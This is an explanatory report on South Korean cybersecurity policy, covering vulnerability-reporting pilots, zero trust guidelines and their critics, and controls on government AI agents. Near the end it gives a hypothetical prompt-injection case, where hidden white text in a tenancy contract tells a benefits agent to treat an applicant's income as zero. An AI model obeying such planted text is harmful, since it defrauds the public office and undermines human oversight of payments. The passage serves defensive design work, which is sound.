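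American experience supports the idea, though less clearly than the roadmap implies. In 2016 the US defence department invited 1,410 hackers to test its systems for 24 days. They sent 1,189 reports, of which 138 described valid flaws. The exercise cost $75,000, and the department said a conventional audit would have cost more than $1 million, but somebody still had to read more than 1,000 invalid reports. According to the roadmap, a $40,000 reward also saved Tesla a recall costing about 24 billion won, after researchers found they could interfere with a moving car's brakes. But Tesla repaired its cars wirelessly, so it is not clear that it would otherwise have needed a recall.

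It is hard to establish how much of the plan is Lee Won-tae's work. The committee issued it in its own name, after talks with the hacker platform HackerOne, five rounds of consultation with ministries and a hearing for civil-society members. His name does not appear in the roadmap. He probably had some influence as chair of the security special committee, but that is not enough to call the roadmap his. His connection to the planned "K-AI cybersecurity framework" is clearer, because 박 reported in September 2026 that the security special committee itself would draw it up.

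### How far the pilot has got

Fifteen organisations joined the pilot, more than the five to ten suggested in the roadmap. Digital Today's *South Korea pilots always-on vulnerability reporting and remediation scheme* lists seven companies, including LG Uplus, Nexon and Samsung Life Insurance, and eight public bodies and services, including a vaccination service and a traffic information centre. Applications opened on 29 May. Finders had to take ethics training before they could search for flaws, and the organisers planned to let them use AI. The search was due to run until November, so on that timetable it is now over, and results are due at the end of 2026. The committee was already listing the roadmap among its main achievements in September, before the pilot's results were available.

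The prizes total 20 million won, less than a fifth of what the American exercise cost ten years earlier. Applicants must be South Korean nationals, which makes them easier to vet and, if necessary, prosecute, but excludes most of the world's researchers. The team that found Tesla's flaw worked for the Chinese company Tencent, so a similar rule there would probably have excluded it.

### More flaws than anyone can repair

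A 90-day deadline depends on owners being able to keep up with the reports. Glasswing's first report, in May 2026, counted more than 16,000 flaws in participants' software and in open-source code, which anyone may reuse and volunteers often maintain.

Imagine a software company that can repair ten flaws a week. If AI-assisted researchers send it 30 a week, the backlog grows by 20 a week. After seven weeks, 140 flaws are waiting, and a new one at the back of the queue will wait 14 weeks, which is already longer than 90 days. In general, if *r* reports arrive each week and the company repairs *m*, with *r* greater than *m*, the wait after *t* weeks is

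(*r* − *m*)*t* / *m*

The company can repair the most dangerous flaws first, if it can identify them, but it must still decide whether to publish the others on schedule. Doing so would show attackers which flaws remain unrepaired, but withholding them would leave customers unprotected against an attacker whose own AI finds the same flaws. Even a repair protects only the customers who install it, and anyone can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what was wrong.

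The government responded on 29 May with a plan described in the Asia Business Daily's *Government to Launch Joint Public-Private System for AI Cyber Threats* (2026). A new vulnerability management centre at KISA will collect information about flaws and fixes and send it, with advice on what to do, to about 28,000 company security chiefs, C-TAS members, and government and military situation rooms. Large companies must keep track of their own systems and install fixes, and the responsible ministries will check on them. Small firms will get a web tool that assesses their security and help listing the open-source components in their software. The ministry also plans to let them use advanced AI models to inspect their code, and has turned first to OpenAI's access programme for governments to obtain those models.

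Most of this should help the people who install patches hear about them sooner, and it builds on the sharing system that Lee expanded. It does much less for the programmers who have to write the patches. Using AI to inspect small firms' code could even add to the programmers' backlog unless the same tools also help fix the flaws they find. In the longer term, the government is counting on Korean technology, including the security model led by Naver Cloud and another for the public sector, which The Korea Times' *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year* reported.

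### The argument over slowing down

One way to shorten the queue of software flaws would be to slow the development of the AI models that find them. Calls for a slower pace came mainly from large US technology companies. The usual argument is that developers are making AI more capable faster than anyone can learn to test and control it, and that no company can safely slow down alone because its rivals would overtake it. A few months' delay before the next powerful model becomes widely available would give software owners time to repair the flaws the last one found.

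The National AI Strategy Committee rejected a slowdown in AI development on 1 October 2026. Its full-time vice chair, Ha Jung-woo, accepted that advances in AI had increased the risks, but said South Korea needed its own safe frontier AI to become one of the top three AI powers (박, 2026, *국가AI전략위 “AI 속도조절 없다”…역량 키우며 검증·통제 강화 제안*). The country had to catch up with the United States and China while competing with others for third place. The committee proposed speeding up testing and control as development continued. Ha was speaking for the committee, so his remarks don't show what Lee Won-tae thinks about a slowdown.

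This is a fairly strong reason for South Korea not to slow down alone. Mythos is an American model, so a Korean pause would not have delayed it and would have left Korean defenders with fewer tools of their own. It is a much weaker reason to oppose a slowdown that also bound the United States and China, because South Korea would not fall further behind and its companies would gain time for repairs. Faster testing and control would also need many security specialists, and Lee Sang-keun pointed out in April that the country does not have them.

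## Zero trust: from the 2022 forum to permissions for AI agents

Even if the reporting scheme works well, some owners will not fix their software in time, and some attackers will get in. Zero trust limits what those attackers can do next. Defenders assume someone has already breached the network and verify every request for access, even from inside. The science ministry and KISA took up the idea in October 2022, 21 months after Lee Won-tae joined the agency.

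### Why the boundary stopped working

Companies used to keep their computers in offices and their data in their own server rooms, with a firewall between them and the internet. Staff inside the firewall could open most systems without further checks. South Korea also has a stricter version called network separation, which keeps work systems apart from the internet. According to *Suggestions for Promoting Zero Trust in Korea* (Kim, Kim and Kwon, 2024), it became compulsory for public institutions in 2006. It spread through finance after networks at broadcasters and financial companies went down in 2013.

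This works while people and data stay inside. An accountant who works from home connects from outside, and if her employer rents cloud servers, the data she needs is outside too. The office firewall then protects much less. Attackers can also pose as staff. The Asia Business Daily reported that the hacking group Lapsus$ stole internal data from Nvidia and Microsoft by hijacking employees' accounts.

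### One stolen password

Suppose an accountant at an insurance company types her password into a fake login page. Under the old model, the only serious check happens when someone connects to the network. The attacker uses her password to connect through the company's remote-access service, and his computer then counts as part of the office network. He scans the network, finds a customer database with an old flaw, and copies the data.

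South Korea's first zero trust guideline has three main principles, which The Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Trust, Keep Verifying... Government Establishes 'Zero Trust Guidelines'* sets out. Each would obstruct the attacker at a different point:

- **Stronger authentication.** The company asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code on the accountant's phone, and keeps checking after she has logged in. An unfamiliar laptop would prompt another check.
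- **Micro-segmentation.** The company divides its servers into small groups with separate rules. If the attacker tricks the accountant into reading out the code, he reaches the accounting system. He cannot move on to the customer database, because accountants have no reason to enter that segment.
- **Software-defined perimeters.** Software puts a boundary around each resource and opens a connection only for an approved user and device. The database does not answer the attacker's scan, so he cannot look for the old flaw.

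A "policy decision point" decides whether to allow a request, and a "policy enforcement point" opens or blocks the connection.

Zero trust makes a stolen password much less useful, but the attacker can still do whatever the accountant is allowed to do in the accounting system, such as paying a false invoice.

### The forum and the first guideline

The ministry and KISA launched a forum on zero trust and software supply-chain security on 26 October 2022. Its members included the games company NCSoft, LG Electronics, security firms and research institutes, according to Cha, in *Global Hacking Surge... Ministry of Science and ICT Launches Public-Private Cybersecurity Forum*. Two subcommittees worked on each subject. They planned to test the ideas in real workplaces and eventually turn them into national standards.

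Supply-chain security means checking the components of a program and every step by which it reaches the customer. The standard example is the attack on the US company SolarWinds, discovered in December 2020. Attackers broke into the server that distributed updates for its network-monitoring product, and about 18,000 organisations installed an update containing malicious code (이만희, 2022, *"공급망 보안" 특집호 발간에 즈음하여*).

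The two subjects belong together because each covers a gap in the other. Zero trust could have limited the infected monitoring program's access, but a login check would not have revealed that a trusted supplier's update was malicious. A list of components would have helped customers find the affected version, but it would not have contained an intruder. Heung Youl Youm made a similar case for combining them in remarks to an international workshop in August 2023.

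Guideline 1.0 followed on 9 July 2023, and the first pilots ran in the second half of that year. KISA worked on each step with the ministry during Lee Won-tae's term. However, Vice Minister Park Yun-kyu spoke for the government on both the forum and the guideline, and the press accounts do not quote Lee. As with the ChatGPT warnings, Lee was responsible for KISA's work, but there is little sign that the idea was his.

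In September 2023, critics were complaining that zero trust had become a marketing term. "All companies say they are implementing Zero Trust," Choi Young-jun, a KISA team leader, told reporters, according to The Asia Business Daily. But he said it was a concept and would not make security perfect. He added that the US defence department had set itself a ten-year target, and that companies also needed to limit the inconvenience to employees.

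### A government cannot choose its users

The Yoon Suk-yeol government wanted to apply the same model to Digital Platform Government, its programme to join up public data and services on shared platforms. In April 2023 the presidential committee in charge announced a national plan to adopt zero trust.

A government has to serve citizens, businesses and officials on whatever devices they own, whereas a company knows its employees, can give each of them a security key and can refuse connections from old laptops. Mok and Lee (2023), in *Consideration of Digital Platform Government with Zero Trust*, add that government users log in by different methods, including financial certificates, private single sign-on services and a digital ID from KISA. They found no concrete plan for how much trust to place in each method. If the government requires the strongest method for every service, it will lock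 out some of the people who most need those services, but attackers will use the weakest method it accepts.

The programme also favoured private clouds. South Korea's cloud security certificate had three grades from January 2023. The upper two matter most for sensitive public data, but Mok and Lee wrote that only the lowest was in use so far and that the detailed controls for the other two still needed work.

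The two policies also conflict somewhat, because Digital Platform Government was supposed to remove the walls between agencies' data, while micro-segmentation adds walls. They can coexist if a wall opens for one narrow request at a time. For example, a welfare office could ask the tax office whether a person earns less than a certain amount, and get a yes or no without seeing the tax return. Somebody has to write and maintain the rules for every such exchange, which is a lot of work for a whole government.

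Public-sector policy has since moved away from mandatory network separation. A new national framework classifies data by risk instead, Digital Today reported, citing the security company Illumio.

### Critics of the first pilots

The ministry spent about 1 billion won on the first pilots. Two consortia, led by SGA Solutions and Private Technology, installed systems at public bodies, telecoms operators and financial companies. Hackers from the security company Enki WhiteHat then attacked the systems.

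Kim and colleagues compared the results with American and Korean guidance. They reviewed published designs, mainly SGA's because SGA had given the most detail, and did not run new tests of the systems.

Kim and colleagues found that SGA had built stronger authentication and Private Technology had built a software-defined perimeter, but neither had built micro-segmentation. SGA did isolate web browsers to keep outside threats from spreading, but the researchers did not count this as micro-segmentation because it does nothing about a threat already inside. They argued that a complete system needs all three. That is a lot to ask of a small pilot, but they had good reason, since companies would probably copy whatever the government paid for.

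SGA's access checks were also too slow. Its system gave each request a trust score and repeated some checks at set intervals, but could not respond to events as they happened. If the interval were an hour, for example, and malware appeared on a laptop five minutes after a check, the attacker would have 55 minutes to use the laptop's access before the next one.

Kim and colleagues' other main complaint was that Enki WhiteHat judged "maturity", meaning how fully an organisation had adopted zero trust, by counting successful attacks. They argued that a penetration test covers only part of a system for a short time, relies mostly on known weaknesses, and cannot assess matters such as governance. They wanted evaluators to measure maturity against a recognised model and use attacks to test whether the defences worked.

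They are right that these are different measurements. But the attacks are probably more informative for a company deciding whether zero trust is worth the money, because they can reveal an open route that a checklist misses.

Kim and colleagues compared Guideline 1.0 with 160 items in the maturity model of the US cybersecurity agency CISA and found that the guideline lacked about 32% of them. The match was worst for data, at 25%. The missing items included keeping an inventory of data and classifying it by sensitivity. Without an inventory, a company may not know where its customer records are, and so can't put them in a protected segment.

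The ministry and KISA released Guideline 2.0 on 3 December 2024, almost 11 months after Lee Won-tae left. The table lists the criticisms alongside the changes described in The Asia Business Daily's *AI Era Security Reference... Free Distribution of 'Zero Trust Guidelines 2.0'*.

| Criticism | Change in Guideline 2.0 |
|---|---|
| Three maturity levels, against four in the American model | Four levels |
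| Vague criteria that evaluators could read in different ways | More detail for each level, with checklists |
| General advice with few practical examples | Detailed procedures for adoption and results from the pilots |
| About 32% of the American items missing | More detail on each part of the network, but no count of the items added |
| Maturity judged by penetration tests | Checklists offer an alternative |
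| No micro-segmentation in the pilots | Only new pilots could fix this |

So Guideline 2.0 addresses the complaints about structure better than those about what companies had built. Kim and colleagues' paper came out the same month, so the guideline was not a reply to it, but the ministry and its advisers had probably noticed some of the same problems.

Kim and colleagues also proposed adding zero trust to the national security management certificate that KT, LG Uplus and Coupang held. They thought zero trust could improve 58.5% of the certificate's detailed items, or 87.7% excluding those on handling personal data. Changing the certificate might achieve more than issuing another guideline, because companies that meet certain conditions must hold the certificate but can ignore a guideline.

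The 2026 pilot comes closer to the continuous checking that the critics wanted. One consortium is testing a system at HanaTour, a travel company with staff overseas. After login, the system will keep analysing the user's behaviour, device and surroundings and require more proof if something looks wrong, according to Biometric Update's *Hancomwith joins South Korea's 2026 Zero Trust pilot with SASE‑based security model*.

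Adoption elsewhere seems slow. LG Uplus already uses multi-factor login, device checks and automatic threat detection. Yet when it assessed itself in 2025 using Guideline 2.0 and the American model, it rated its main areas "initial", the second of that model's four levels. *"AI가 행동하는 시대, 시스템 신뢰 다시 설계해야"* (방, 2026) reports that one of its managers disclosed this at a workshop. Smaller firms are unlikely to be further ahead.

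### Lee's statement of August 2026

Lee Won-tae wrote about these questions himself on 30 August 2026, in a Facebook post that 방 reported. Civil servants had begun to write code with AI and to connect government systems with outside data using agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks themselves. Lee warned that without common security standards and tools for checking this work, "the speed of innovation could become the speed of risk".

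He asked for a security system covering public-sector AI from development to operation, and for two kinds of record-keeping.

The first is an AI bill of materials (AIBOM), a list of the models, data and software components in an AI system. It extends the supply-chain idea from the 2022 forum. If someone discovers that an attacker has tampered with a widely used model, an office with good AIBOMs can quickly find which of its agents use it. But the list describes the system before it goes into service, and an agent may pick a new outside tool while working. Sokjoon Lee, the Gachon University professor who co-wrote the paper with Mok, therefore wants an AIBOM that also checks what an agent calls on in operation. He argued for this in a June talk reported by 김기찬 (2026), in *"AI도 제로트러스트 대상...행위주체에 포함해야"*.

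The second is management of non-human identities (NHIs), the accounts and credentials under which programs and agents act. 전자신문's *AI 에이전트 시대, 아이덴티티 거버넌스의 기준은 '최소 권한'이다* (2026) gives examples such as service accounts and API keys (long passwords that one program uses to call another). The personnel department has an employee's account closed when the employee leaves, but there may be nobody to do the same when a civil servant stops using an agent, and the agent's key then keeps working.

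Lee Won-tae also called for a move "from access control to action control". Access control governs whether an agent may open a tax record, while action control governs what it does with the record. He asked who had given an AI its authority, whether anyone could trace its decisions and actions, and whether anyone could withdraw that authority and stop the system if it behaved abnormally.

These are good questions, but Lee raised them in a Facebook post, not a policy, and he did not say who would keep the AIBOMs or how quickly an office should be able to stop an agent. Others had already made similar arguments. Anthropic recommended zero trust for companies' AI agents in a June white paper, according to 박진형 (2026), in *앤트로픽, AI 에이전트 보안 백서 공개*. Sokjoon Lee's talk came the same month.

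### An application for a rent allowance

Suppose a citizen applies to her district office for a rent allowance. An AI agent reads her form, checks her income with the tax office, and approves or refuses the payment. It passes her scanned tenancy contract to another agent, which extracts the text.

To establish who granted the authority, the office needs to give each agent a separate account and record which official is responsible for it and what it may do. If the agent uses the official's login instead, the tax office's log might show that official opening 400 income records at two in the morning, and nobody could tell which ones a person had opened. At the workshop, the head of the security company Octatco proposed using existing technical standards to narrow the permission each time one agent delegates to another. In this example, the document-reading agent could open only this contract,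 and only for this application.

Tracing the decision requires a log of the records and documents the agent used, the model version and the rule it applied. The log might show that the agent refused the allowance because it had read a rent of 500,000 won as 5 million. The agent's own explanation is weaker evidence, because a model can give a plausible reason that had little to do with its decision. *AI 에이전트 시대, 우리는 누구에게 질문할 것인가* (김태형, 2026) reports May 2026 advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that an agent is not ready for use if people cannot understand, watch or isolate its behaviour.

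Revoking the agents' authority is hard because they may be able to keep acting until their digital passes expire. Suppose the passes last an hour and the agents together decide 20 applications a minute. If an official cancels their authority just after they renew their passes, and other systems check only the expiry time, the agents could make another 1,200 decisions. Checking with the issuer before every action would stop them almost at once, but it would slow the service and make it depend on the issuer's computers. Octatco's head suggested measuring how long it takes to block agents further down the chain after authority is withdrawn. A public office could reasonably set a maximum for that time before it lets an agent make payments.

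### When a permitted action does harm

Zero trust addresses much of this. If a thief steals the agent's key and uses it from an unknown computer, the system can refuse the request. If the agent tries to open the applicant's medical records, the policy decision point can block it, because deciding on a rent allowance does not require them.

Zero trust helps much less when the agent does harm with permissions it needs for its job. In an attack called prompt injection, an applicant could hide a line of white text in the contract telling the agent to treat her income as zero. The agent is supposed to read the contract and approve payments, so every access looks normal. Even without an attack, the agent could misread an applicant's rent and refuse her.

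Octatco's head proposed comparing what a person approved with what the agent is about to do, immediately before it acts. This works well if an official has approved something specific, such as a payment of 300,000 won to a named person. If the official has only approved "process today's applications", the comparison would not catch a wrongful refusal, because refusing an application is one way of processing it.

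The ministry and KISA published a zero trust guide for AI agents on 6 November 2026, about ten weeks after Lee Won-tae's post. It covers agents' identities, permissions, actions and outside connections, and human control over them. Sokjoon Lee, who led the writing, argues in *에이전틱 AI 시대, 보안 패러다임은 어떻게 달라져야 하나* (2026) that legitimate access does not make every action taken with it legitimate. According to 김도현's *KISA, 자율 AI 에이전트 대상 보안 가이드 2.0 개발* (2026), KISA had also begun work on a broader AI security guide for autonomous agents.

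Sokjoon Lee and the LG Uplus manager both favour limiting an agent's autonomy as well as its access. In the rent example, the agent could approve simple cases below a fixed amount, while an official would decide large payments and all refusals. This would protect honest applicants from most of the agent's mistakes, but small frauds could still get through. The official would also need enough time to read the files, because someone who has to sign 300 refusals a day will probably start signing them unread.
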